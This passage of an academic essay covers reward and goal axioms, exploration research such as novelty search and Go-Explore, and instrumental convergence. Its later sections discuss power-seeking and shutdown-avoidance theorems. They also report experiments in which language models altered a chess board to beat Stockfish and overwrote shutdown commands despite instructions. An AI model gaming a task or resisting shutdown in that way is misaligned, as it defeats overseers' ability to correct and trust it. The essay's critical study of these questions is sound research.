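The first four are the standard axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to show when a person's preferences can be represented by expected utility. They are already enough for a trivial version of the hypothesis, in which the reward for each step is however much it improves the whole history so far. But an agent might need a perfect memory of everything that had happened to compute such a reward. The fifth axiom makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest observation and action alone, which researchers call a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

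u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is its discount. In the banking game, r is the current value when the player banks and 0 when she builds, and γ is always 1. When banking ends the game, γ for banking becomes 0, so nothing after it counts.

Even a simple goal can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the player cares only about whether she reaches 5 points. On their own, the endings "bank 3" and "build" are equally useless to her, since neither reaches 5. But if she has just banked 3, the first ending brings her to 6 and the second leaves her at 3. The earlier step has created a difference in value between the endings, which multiplying their original difference of zero cannot do. She can fix this by including the running total in what she observes, so that banking 3 from a total of 0 and banking 3 from a total of 3 count as different steps.

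Bowling and colleagues describe a similar repair for an agent that dislikes risk. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation in its total enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do only if it remembers. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (2021)* had shown that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in some environments, although efficient algorithms can tell when one can and construct it. Bowling and colleagues analyse one such task, which is to take different actions in two places, no matter which action goes where. This task violates the fifth axiom because the right action in one place depends on the action taken in the other.

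Hard limits cause a different problem. Suppose a self-driving taxi must earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy on average. Plan A earns 4 and uses 10, and plan B earns 10 but uses 12, so the operator must prefer A. Now suppose she flips a fair coin to decide between following a plan and leaving the taxi parked, which earns and uses nothing. On average, the coin flip with A earns 2 and uses 5, and the one with B earns 5 and uses 6. Both are within the limit, so she now prefers the one with B, which violates independence. A defender of the hypothesis could say that her limit was never meant to be absolute, and that a large enough penalty for energy use would express what she wanted. This is surely true in some cases, but it is a claim about what she wants, and the theorem does not support it.

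For open-ended goals, completeness is the most demanding axiom. The writer may be unable to say whether a memoir with more style is better than an oral history with more history in it, yet not consider them equally good. If she were indifferent, she would prefer a slightly better memoir to the oral history, and she may not. Bowling and colleagues make the same distinction between indifference and having no preference, using justice and mercy as their example, and note that other theorists have dropped completeness. They describe their result as neither a confirmation nor a refutation of the hypothesis. The writer could satisfy the axiom by deciding how she would trade style against history in every possible case, but she would have to specify her goal in enormous detail, and the theorem provides no method for doing so.

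Nor does a reward guarantee that there is something best to do. In the endless game, a simple reward represents the player's preferences correctly: each later stopping point is better than the one before, and never stopping is worst of all. She can have a perfectly good scoring rule and still have no best plan. (Bowling and colleagues prove their theorem for a finite set of observations, which this game exceeds, but they suspect that it extends to cases like this.)

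### What the score is for

A goal also determines which differences an agent can ignore. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) give the example of someone walking to a park. All routes are equivalent if she only wants to get there, but if she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café. Someone who wants only the score can likewise treat any two games that end on 6 as equivalent. Most players would not, since one game may have been tense and the other dull. Amir and colleagues doubt that rewards set from outside can easily explain playful activities, which they think people more often pursue out of motives such as curiosity or absorption.

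The philosopher Bernard Suits distinguished three goals a runner in a race might have: to cross the line ahead of the others, to win, and to take part in a race. She could cross the line first by cutting across the infield, but she would not have won. For Suits, playing a game means trying to bring about some state of affairs under rules that forbid more efficient ways of doing it, and accepting those rules because they make the activity possible.

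If a player planning backward from a score wanted only for the score sheet to read 6, her shortest means-end chain would be to pick up a pencil and write it. Nobody who wants to score 6 would consider this a clever solution, because that goal already excludes it. Suits's definition fits games like chess less well, because checkmate is hard to describe without mentioning the rules. A defender can say that an arrangement of pieces exists whether or not anyone reached it legally, but it counts as checkmate only because of how the pieces are allowed to move.

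C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher of games, distinguishes two reasons people adopt such goals. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings. A striving player tries to win because she wants the struggle. People ordinarily choose means for the sake of ends, but she adopts the end for the sake of pursuing it. Nguyen calls such ends disposable because she can take one up for a game and drop it afterward without losing anything she cares about.

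An achievement player could be glad to have the table for the banking game, because it guarantees 6 points every time, but it ruins the game for a striving player, since it leaves nothing to work out. While playing, though, the striving player reasons about means exactly as the achievement player does, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other.

Nguyen argues that the striving player, who wants an enjoyable struggle, really does have the end of winning. A sceptic may object that winning is just a means to the struggle, or that she is only pretending to care. Nguyen points to games such as Twister, where falling over is the funniest part but is funny only if the players were trying to stay up. So she has to pursue the goal wholeheartedly for a while, even though it isn't why she plays. This seems right about Twister, though it doesn't show how common striving play is. Many people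 play both for the struggle and to win, and some sulk when they lose.

In a game, then, a score can completely determine what counts as a means even though the player does not ultimately care about the score. Nguyen worries about what happens when people treat scores outside games the same way and fail to drop them afterwards, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and rather inexplicit values enters a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version of them, and comes to reason from that version instead. A person who takes up walking for her health may end up caring about her step count, and a scholar who wanted to understand something may end up caring about citations.

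One objection is that people often need such numbers, as the novelist needs her policy of writing 2,000 words a week. But if she were making the book worse by padding chapters to reach the total, she could change the policy, and she would be captured if she kept padding instead.

A harder objection is that her original value may have been so vague that the number improved it. If people are supposed to make their ends more specific, it is not obvious why "sell a hundred thousand copies" is a worse way to do so than "write an oral history of the village". Richardson's conditions help because a bad book can sell a hundred thousand copies, so the sales target replaces the end of writing a good book without specifying it. But people sometimes replace their ends for good reasons, so this does not show that the writer is worse off. Nguyen's complaint is that other people designed the measure for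 their own purposes, usually to let an institution compare many cases, and did not fit it to her life. A publisher needs to compare a cookbook with a thriller, and can do so by sales. The writer only has to decide what to do with her own book, so she can use distinctions that would be useless to the publisher, such as whether the old fisherman recognises himself in his chapter.

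## Planning when the aim is to explore

Someone who wants a high score may have to explore before she knows how to get one. Suppose a player can choose between two machines. The first always gives 5 points a round. She has never tried the second, which either always gives 9 or always gives 0, and she thinks these are equally likely. If she has one round left, she should use the first machine, because the second would give her only 4.5 points on average.

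With ten rounds left, she should start with the second machine. If it pays 9, she stays with it and scores 90. If it pays 0, she has wasted one round, and she scores 45 by using the first machine for the other nine. Her average is 67.5 points, against 50 if she never tries the second machine. With n rounds left, trying it first is worth

½ × 9n + ½ × 5(n − 1) = 7n − 2.5

and staying with the first machine is worth 5n, so trying the second is better whenever she has at least two rounds. She doesn't even need good odds. If the chance that it pays 9 is p, trying it first is worth 45 + 45p over ten rounds, which beats 50 as long as p is more than one in nine.

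Here exploring is a means, and the score and the number of rounds anchor it completely. She can use them to work out, by backward induction, what is worth learning (how many points the machine gives, not who built it), how many points exploring will lose her (half a point on average in the first round), and when to stop exploring (after one try). But she can do this only because she already knows how many points the second machine might give. Someone walking into an unfamiliar valley has no list of what she might find there, and she may not be after a score at all.

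### Exploring for its own sake

In the *Metaphysics* (Book IX, chapter 6), Aristotle distinguishes activities from processes. Building a house is a process because it is incomplete until the house is finished, and then it is over. Someone who is looking at a thing has already seen it, so seeing is an activity, complete at every moment without having to reach an endpoint.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya draws a similar distinction in *Midlife* (2017), using two terms from linguistics. Walking home is "telic" because it aims at a final state, being home. Wandering with no destination is "atelic" because a person can stop doing it but can't finish it. Setiya is interested in what this means for a good life, since someone who cares only about telic projects ends each one by succeeding at it. An atelic end poses a problem for planning because it has no final state from which to reason backward.

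Whether exploring is atelic depends on how one describes it. If a walker explores a valley in a week, she has finished, but if she explores it for a week, she may not have. Aristotle counts walking and learning as processes, and exploring a valley consists largely of both, so perhaps it is a series of processes, such as climbing a ridge and finding out what lies behind it. The explorer can finish each of these and still have more exploring to do. She will have plenty of definite goals along the way, but she gets them from what she comes across, because the aim of exploring does not specify them.

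Bernard Suits described games with the same structure. A closed game, such as chess, has a goal that ends the game when someone achieves it. An open game has no such goal, and the players try to keep the game going by making moves that enable further moves. Two people trying to keep a table tennis rally alive are playing an open game. They can still reason about means. Each should return the ball gently and within the other's reach, even though a smash would win the point in an ordinary match.

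Although exploring has no finish, an explorer can plan backward from a definite state, such as still exploring on Friday. She will need food that day, so she has to carry five days' supplies, which means she has to shop before she leaves. She also needs the week off work and a lamp if she means to enter caves, and she has reason not to jump off ledges because she needs sound ankles to continue.

A map helps an explorer tell new ground from old. She needs to do this because someone who walks round the same field every day soon stops exploring it, whereas the table tennis players can repeat the same shot all afternoon. If two paths are otherwise alike, she should take the one she hasn't walked.

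None of this would lead her to a discovery she has not yet conceived. Suppose there is a cave behind a waterfall, with paintings on its walls that nobody knows about. If she had thought of the paintings, she could work backward from standing in front of them to finding a dry ledge beside the water. Since she hasn't, she has no reason to see the ledge as a step toward anything. The goal "discover something interesting" doesn't help, because regression needs an action she knows would achieve the goal, and she knows of none. She can still make discoveries more likely, whatever they turn out to be, by carrying the lamp, looking behind things and leaving her afternoons free.

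It seems possible to explore for its own sake, even though exploring also brings knowledge and skill. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) reviews an idea from robotics and psychology that evolution gave animals motives to explore because the knowledge and skills they pick up tend to be useful later. A child poking about in a pond need not have any of those uses in mind, so although they may explain why she likes ponds, she can't reason backward from them to decide where to poke next.

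Such an end is also hard to check under the definition that Sigaud and his co-authors propose. They call a process open-ended if, from time to time and over an infinite horizon, it produces things that an observer considers novel. Novelty therefore depends on the observer, since a valley can be new to a visitor but familiar to the shepherds who work in it. And because the horizon is infinite, no finite trip could establish that the novelties will keep coming.

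### Visiting every square

The explorer could make her goal definite by drawing a grid of sixteen squares over a map of the valley and resolving to visit them all. She could then say that just before she succeeds, she must have visited fifteen squares and be next to the last one. If she starts in a corner and goes up one column and down the next, she needs fifteen moves, and no route takes fewer. She can also compare two routes and tell when she has succeeded and can stop.

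By Richardson's conditions, though, she has replaced her end rather than specified it, because she could visit every square without exploring any of them, for instance by looking only at her feet. The new goal gives her no reason to linger at the waterfall once she has ticked off its square. It leaves out everything beyond the edge of the map and gives her nothing to do after the sixteenth square. Smaller squares would make her less likely to miss the cave, but she would have more of them to visit, and to choose a sensible size she would need some idea of how big the things worth finding are.

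For some purposes these losses don't matter. A search party looking for a lost child should use a grid. An explorer might also adopt a grid for a day, as Nguyen's striving player adopts the goal of winning, because it will take her to places she would otherwise skip.

### Problems without a specific goal

Psychologists have tested what people do when a problem comes without a specific goal. Suppose a car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for 5 seconds. If a teacher asks how far it goes, a beginner typically works backward. Distance is average speed times time, so she needs the average speed. That is half the final speed, so she needs the final speed, which is acceleration times time. She knows both of those, so she can now calculate the final speed (10 metres per second), the average speed (5 metres per second) and the distance (25 metres).

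If the teacher asks her to calculate whatever she can, she typically works forward. She multiplies acceleration by time because she has both numbers, then sees what the result lets her calculate next. She ends up doing the same three calculations, but she never has to keep unfinished subgoals in her head. People who practise this way also tend to learn more about how the problems work. According to John Sweller's cognitive load theory, this is because working backward takes up the attention a learner needs for noticing patterns.

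Sweller and Marvin Levine reported an early result of this kind in 1982, using mazes and other puzzles. The more people knew about the goal, the less they learned about the structure of the puzzle. In 1996, Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak had people learn to control a simulated tank of sea animals by changing conditions such as temperature and salt. Some had a target from the start, while others explored before they heard of one. The explorers learned more about how the tank worked and did better when the researchers set a new target. Unlike Sweller, Vollmeyer and her colleagues explain this by saying that people with a target try to reduce their distance from it, much as the General Problem Solver did, while people without one are more likely to test hypotheses about the rules.

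Later experiments have repeated the basic finding. *Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* (2008) reports that people solved problems more accurately after learning with a nonspecific goal, whether they learned by acting or only by watching. In *Instructional compensation for age-related cognitive declines* (2001), younger and older adults learned mazes with either a specific or a nonspecific goal. The younger adults did better with both kinds of goal, but their lead was much smaller when the goal was nonspecific. Cognitive load theory predicts this result if older adults have less attention to spare.

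This advantage doesn't always hold, however. In three experiments reported in *When the goal gets in the way*, Pretz and Zimmerman asked people to predict which way a balance scale would tip. The rule is to multiply each weight by its distance from the middle, so 3 units at distance 2 balance 2 units at distance 3. Some people with a nonspecific goal discovered the rule. But among people who never discovered it, those with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on the difficult problems. So exploring helped if it led to the rule, but otherwise it could leave people worse off. *Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review of rival explanations, also reports studies in which specific goals helped people learn.

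So people without a specific goal often stop working backward, but they keep working. Still, the car problem favours working forward because it has only a few unknowns. A student who calculates everything she can will soon find the distance, whether or not anyone asked for it. The participants were also exploring because a researcher had told them to, so their results are much stronger evidence about exploring as a way to learn than about exploring for its own sake.

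### Rewarding robots for ending up somewhere new

Computer scientists found a far larger effect in a different kind of search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In such a search, a computer tests a population of networks, gives each a score, and breeds new ones from the high scorers with small random changes. The usual score was how close the robot finished to the exit. In the alternative, novelty search, a robot scored well if it finished far from where other robots had finished. The score ρ of a finishing point x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours among current robots and an archive of earlier ones:

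ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

If k is 2 and the nearest finishing points are 3 and 5 units away, the robot scores their average, 4. A robot stuck in a dead end where many others have finished scores close to 0, however near the exit it is.

Both mazes had dead ends close to the exit. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times per maze and added a control in which the computer chose parents at random.

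| How the computer chose parents | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40, after 56,334 trials on average | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40, after 18,274 trials on average | 39 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

To reach the exit of the hard maze, a robot first had to move well away from it. Selecting for closeness to the exit therefore eliminated the robots that were taking the right route, and did no better than selecting at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports similar results from harder mazes. In the most difficult one, selection for closeness failed in all 100 runs, novelty search succeeded in 48, and a related method that rewards results that depart from a prediction succeeded in 67.

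Novelty search also did better than selecting for distance at making a simulated two-legged robot walk, although the reward for falling over in a new way could be as large as the reward for walking well. In 15 simulated seconds, its robots covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance covered 6.8.

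Novelty search turns exploration into a score, so the computer can rank robots without using the location of the exit. But the searcher can't work backward from a high novelty score because, as Lehman and Stanley point out, she doesn't know in advance how to reach the sparse regions, just as she doesn't know how to reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley also still needed the goal to decide when to stop a run, so they checked whether each robot had finished within five units of the exit.

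The outer walls mattered a great deal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could wander into empty space and score well by stopping at a new empty spot. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 runs out of 100, and selection for closeness in 2, which is not a significant difference. Like the robots in the closed maze, a student calculating whatever she can about the car benefits from having few options.

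How well novelty search works also depends on what counts as new. Recording only which square of a grid a robot finished in did little harm. On a four-by-four grid, the worst case, novelty search took about three times as many trials as before but still far outperformed selection for closeness. But when the computer compared robots only by their distance from the exit, it treated places on opposite sides of the exit as the same, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Lehman and Stanley could choose a good measure because they knew that the task was to reach a place. An explorer who doesn't know what she is looking for can't be sure which differences to pay attention to.

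### Remembering the way back

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became a standard test of exploration because players earn points so rarely. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy, and climb another ladder to a key before she scores anything. DQN, a learning program that explored by sometimes acting at random, still had a score of 0 after 200 million frames.

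Researchers tried adding a bonus for unfamiliar situations. If the bonus for the nth visit to a place is 1/√n, a program gets 1 point the first time, about 0.71 the second and 0.1 the hundredth. Such bonuses helped programs get further into the game's 24 rooms. Like the grid, though, a bonus can replace what the designer wanted with something easier to measure. A program whose bonus depends on failing to predict what it sees could collect points indefinitely by watching random static on a screen.

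In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) identify two further problems. Suppose a program explores part of the left corridor, then turns to the right one. By the time it has finished there, it may have used up the bonuses at the start of the left corridor, so nothing draws it back to the part it never reached. They call this detachment. The other problem, derailment, arises when a program keeps trying random moves on the way back to a promising place and so never gets there.

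Their method, Go-Explore, groups similar-looking screens into "cells" and keeps an archive of the cells the program has reached, along with the best route found to each. It picks a cell from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. A second stage trains a program to follow the best routes reliably when the game is slightly unpredictable. This program averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player.

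When the cells recorded what mattered in this game, such as the room, the level and the keys held, the average score rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. An earlier version, in *Go-Explore* (2019), had averaged 666,474 with the same kind of information. Ecoffet and his co-authors found that the test's time limit was now the main constraint on the score. Without it, one program often passed 40 million points, and they saw no sign of a ceiling.

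The main criticism is that Go-Explore returned to a cell by restoring a saved state of the game, which someone exploring a real valley cannot do. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that robots mostly train in simulators anyway, and they also built a version that has to play its way back. Another limitation is that the highest scores depended on people telling the program which features to record. Another group also beat human players on the whole set of Atari games at about the same time by a different method, though on an easier version of the test, according to Ecoffet and colleagues.

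A test with a simulated robot arm suggests that memory accounts for much of Go-Explore's success. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. Neither a standard learning method nor one with novelty bonuses found any reward in a billion frames, even though the second used the same cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves with a fiftieth of the training, and after the second stage the arm succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

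Go-Explore first returns to a cell it has already reached, then explores from there. The first step is ordinary planning because it has a definite goal. The exploring has no target, and in the Atari tests it consisted of random moves. An explorer with a good map can do the same, planning her route to the last ridge she reached and then looking around.

### Whether ambitious goals mislead

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes from the maze experiments that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative a measure of progress toward it will be. Stanley and Lehman later defended this claim for general readers in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). Part of their case comes from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. When researchers set pictures bred this way as targets, the same algorithm couldn't find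 them again.

The mazes are weaker evidence for this than they look. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that both maps are deceptive by design, because their dead ends trap any search for closeness to the exit. Selection for closeness would do better in a maze without such traps, and even on the medium map it eventually worked every time. The Picbreeder result starts from pictures that people had already found by wandering, so it doesn't show how often wandering produces anything worth having. Stories about great inventions that nobody planned don't show this either.

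A goal can also be ambitious without being deceptive, or the reverse. Calculating a trillion digits of pi is ambitious, but every digit is progress. Lehman and Stanley themselves give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull her fingers out. Escaping from it isn't ambitious, but the obvious measure of progress, how far out her fingers are, is misleading because she has to push them inward first.

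In the maze, the problem came from measuring progress by straight-line distance to the exit. If the computer had scored each robot by the length of its remaining path, moving away from the exit would often have counted as progress. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) offers some support for this. It describes a method that has no explicit measure of novelty but produces new behaviour as a by-product of how the researchers set up the environment and the objective. On the same mazes, its results were competitive with novelty search.

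Lehman and Stanley answer that measuring the remaining walk requires a map of the maze, and nobody has a comparable map for a really ambitious goal. This seems right, and it makes their claim more plausible as a warning about measures of progress than as a reason to give up ambitious goals. They don't claim that novelty search solves every problem, and they suggest using it to find a rough solution and then using an objective to improve that solution.

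The finger trap shows how knowledge can change the way someone pursues a goal. Someone who wants to free her fingers and knows how the trap works can easily reason backward: she needs a looser tube to get them out, and she has to push her fingers together to loosen it. Before she knew that, she pulled in pursuit of the same goal. She would have done better to fiddle with the trap for a while, as long as she could still tell when her fingers were free.

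## Acquiring means that serve many possible ends

As well as exploring, Kate, the teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which, can pass her exams, save money, learn to drive and stay out of debt. She can't yet say which career these steps are for, but they would help her whether she became a surgeon or an accountant. Money, skill, information and free time are all-purpose means, which help with so many ends that a person can start acquiring them before she has settled on one.

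In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls defined "primary goods" as things that a rational person wants whatever else she wants. His list includes liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own aims, so he needed a list of goods they could use to compare those principles. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty has little use for more income, but Rawls could reply that nobody would force him to accept it.

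Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 made a similar claim about machines. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He concludes that a superintelligent machine would by default be catastrophic for humanity, because people might threaten its plans and are made of matter it could use.

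### One career or two

Suppose Kate can take an apprenticeship, which leads only to plumbing, or stay at school, which leads to surgery or accountancy. Nobody knows how much she would value each career, so we can treat the three values as independent draws from the same distribution and ignore ties. Each career is then equally likely to be the one she would value most, so the probability that school leads to it is 2/3. If school led to n careers, the probability would be n/(n + 1).

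This is a forecast about someone whose values the forecaster doesn't know. It doesn't give everyone a reason to stay at school. One possible Kate in three would like plumbing best, and if she already knows that, the chance to become a surgeon is worth nothing to her.

If Kate doesn't know her own values, she has a different kind of reason to stay at school. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Plumbing is then worth 1/2 on average, while the better of surgery and accountancy is worth 2/3. (This average equals the earlier probability because the spread is even.) So she should be willing to give up as much as 1/6 to stay at school, but only if she will find out which career she prefers before she has to choose. If she will be just as ignorant when she leaves, school is also worth only 1/2, and she shouldn't give up anything to stay.

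### What holds for most rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) apply this kind of counting to agents that make many choices in a row. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward for each state it visits. They take any assignment of rewards to states, reshuffle it in every possible way, and count how many versions favour each action. If Kate's three careers carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1, there are six versions, and four favour school.

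They prove that one action does at least as well as another in this count if it keeps at least as many options open. More exactly, the futures available after the first action must include a copy of those available after the second, meaning the same pattern with some states swapped in pairs. The agent must also have no other way to reach either set of states. The result holds however heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

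A second theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, and they use the theorem to argue that such agents tend to avoid it. Suppose someone keeps the rules of the video game Pac-Man but reshuffles the rewards. Most versions favour staying alive, because a player who dies immediately can reach only a single "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other states. The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to stand forever on any particular spot in a room. In both cases the agent has many other places to end up, and the argument doesn't assume anything like a survival instinct.

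These theorems concern agents that act optimally and can see everything relevant about their situation. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to systems that learn. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet understand when seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others.

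They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where γ is the discount rate, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the most the agent could earn starting from s. The average is over the rewards the agent might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent in shutdown has a power of 1/2, and one that can choose between two states in which to remain has a power of 2/3, the same as the average values of Kate's two paths.

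Empowerment, another measure of how many options an agent has, does not depend on rewards. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about the state it ends up in. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An explorer who can reach eight places in the next hour has an empowerment of 3 bits, and one trapped at the bottom of a shaft has 0. If the paths are icy and she slides at random, her empowerment falls even if she might still end up in any of the eight places, because her choices no longer determine which one she reaches.

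Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of reachable places doubles. But if the values of options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second option raises the average value of the best one by 1/6, and a tenth raises it by less than 0.01. An explorer who maximised empowerment would therefore value new options long after they had stopped being much use to her. In *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, Ringstrom nevertheless proposes a version of empowerment as a source of goals for agents that keep learning throughout their lives. This would turn a measure of general means into something the agent pursues for its own sake.

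### From useful to worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates Bostrom's claim that having resources or technology would help an agent achieve its ends from his claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. For example, a billion dollars would help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow is not at all likely to seek it, because doing so would take too much time and probably fail.

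A defender of Bostrom might reply that a superintelligent machine could get rich so easily that the drawbacks wouldn't matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the machine's drawbacks are small is already assuming something about its desires. For example, a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has a reason not to stop for anything else, even a fortune it could easily pick up on the way.

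To test the second claim, Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires. In a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. This is consistent with the figure of 2/3 for Kate. She is as likely to prefer plumbing to surgery as the reverse, and the same is true of plumbing and accountancy. School does better than plumbing only because it lets her postpone the choice between surgery and accountancy.

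Gallow accepts that random desires favour acts that leave more choices for later. They also favour acts with more predictable results and, in many decisions, keeping one's present desires. But a bias toward further choices can lead an agent to risk its life. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the plans open to this agent begin with a round of roulette, so if its desires are random, it will probably play.

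The example shows how much depends on the assumption of random desires. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who builds a machine will try to give it particular goals, but they add that it may be hard to find goals that don't encourage it to seek power. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person picking a number from one to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but she probably won't say either.

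### Which outcomes to count

The figure of 2/3 also depends on how one divides the possibilities. Suppose school led only to accountancy, in either of two neighbouring offices that Kate would value equally. There would still be three outcomes, but the probability that the school path contains the best one would be only 1/2.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this weakness against Turner and colleagues. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it, so designers might be able to make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If this conclusion seems absurd because one sheep is much like another, then the number of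 states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

A defender could say that resources open up really different outcomes, whereas Dreamland doesn't. This seems right for Kate, since money would let her train for jobs that have little in common. But the defender then needs to know which differences the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

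Thorstad also points out that agents have several goals at once. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may want power without wanting it enough to destroy all their rivals. These examples show that an argument for catastrophe has to establish how strongly the machine wants power compared with everything else it cares about, which can't be done by counting the ends that power would serve. They don't show that a machine would have such restraint.

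### Unsure of an end, or never satisfied

Kate collects general means because she is unsure of her end, so her reason to collect them weakens as she finds out what she wants. Once she settles on surgery, she can drop bookkeeping and spend her savings on medical school. Her uncertainty also gives her a reason to be careful, since she might come to care about something she is now tempted to sacrifice.

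A player with an unbounded end, such as the highest possible score, may know exactly what she wants. She collects general means because more of them would let her score more, and learning something about her values won't make her stop. In the banking game, building is her general means, and in the version with no last turn she could keep building forever and never bank.

Bostrom writes of raising the chances that an agent will realise its goal, which doesn't quite fit her case because no result would realise hers. His wording doesn't fit the writer's case very well either. Money can raise the probability that she finishes a book, but the probability that the book is good is harder to make sense of while she has left open what would count as good. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is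 to "promote" a goal. For the argument to apply to open-ended goals, that account would need to cover degrees of success as well as the probability of success.

Giving an agent a definite target reduces the incentive to accumulate but may not remove it. A machine whose only goal is to maximise the probability that it has produced exactly ten cakes could keep buying scales and hiring inspectors indefinitely. An agent that satisfices would stop once it was sure enough.

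It is hard to tell from current experiments on language models how much this matters in practice. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI "scheming", describes two experiments that people cite as evidence of power-seeking. In one, models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. They occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when the researchers had told them they couldn't win by normal play. In the other, models received an instruction to shut themselves down while working through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

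Both tasks had definite goals, so neither experiment isolates the effect of leaving a goal open. A model might also overwrite a shutdown command because it gives its original task more weight than a later instruction, rather than to keep its options open. A more informative experiment would give the same model the same task twice, once with a target such as earning $100 and once with an instruction to earn as much as possible. It would then measure how much money, access or computing power the model acquired beyond what it needed.

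Thorstad offers informal evidence on the other side. He told a language model to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This suggests the model didn't take "sole aim" literally, but its answer to one question is weak evidence about what it would do during a long task with real opportunities to gain power.

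### What an end makes necessary

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, traces such behaviour to Aristotle's hypothetical necessity, the idea that some things are necessary for a given end. A house requires bricks and beams, though bricks don't by nature tend to become a house. Fourie regards AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from the people who design, train and use them. Once someone imposes an end on such a system, it may need resources to achieve that end, even if nobody told it to acquire any.

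Other instrumental behaviour may arise by accident, when separate causes meet in a way nobody planned. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market for some other reason and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as normal features of complex artefacts, for instance by shortening the period over which a system plans, rather than try to eliminate them as faults.

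Shortening that period could reduce the benefit of collecting resources, as it does in the banking game. But hypothetical necessity fits open-ended goals less well than it fits houses. Bricks are necessary for a brick house, but not for "creating a good", since the builder could make a ship instead. Until someone specifies an open-ended goal, it requires only what every way of specifying it would require. Kate will probably need to stay alive for any career, but some careers would not require savings or a driving licence. Most all-purpose means are useful for many ends without being necessary for all of them, so she still has to weigh what she would give up to get them.

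Fourie also notes that for Aristotle, hypothetical necessity relates an end to its conditions and is not a claim about deliberation. A tree needs water to grow, but it does not reason about how to get it. So even if an AI system needs resources to achieve its end, we would still have to show that it will recognise this and seek them.

### Paying to keep doors open

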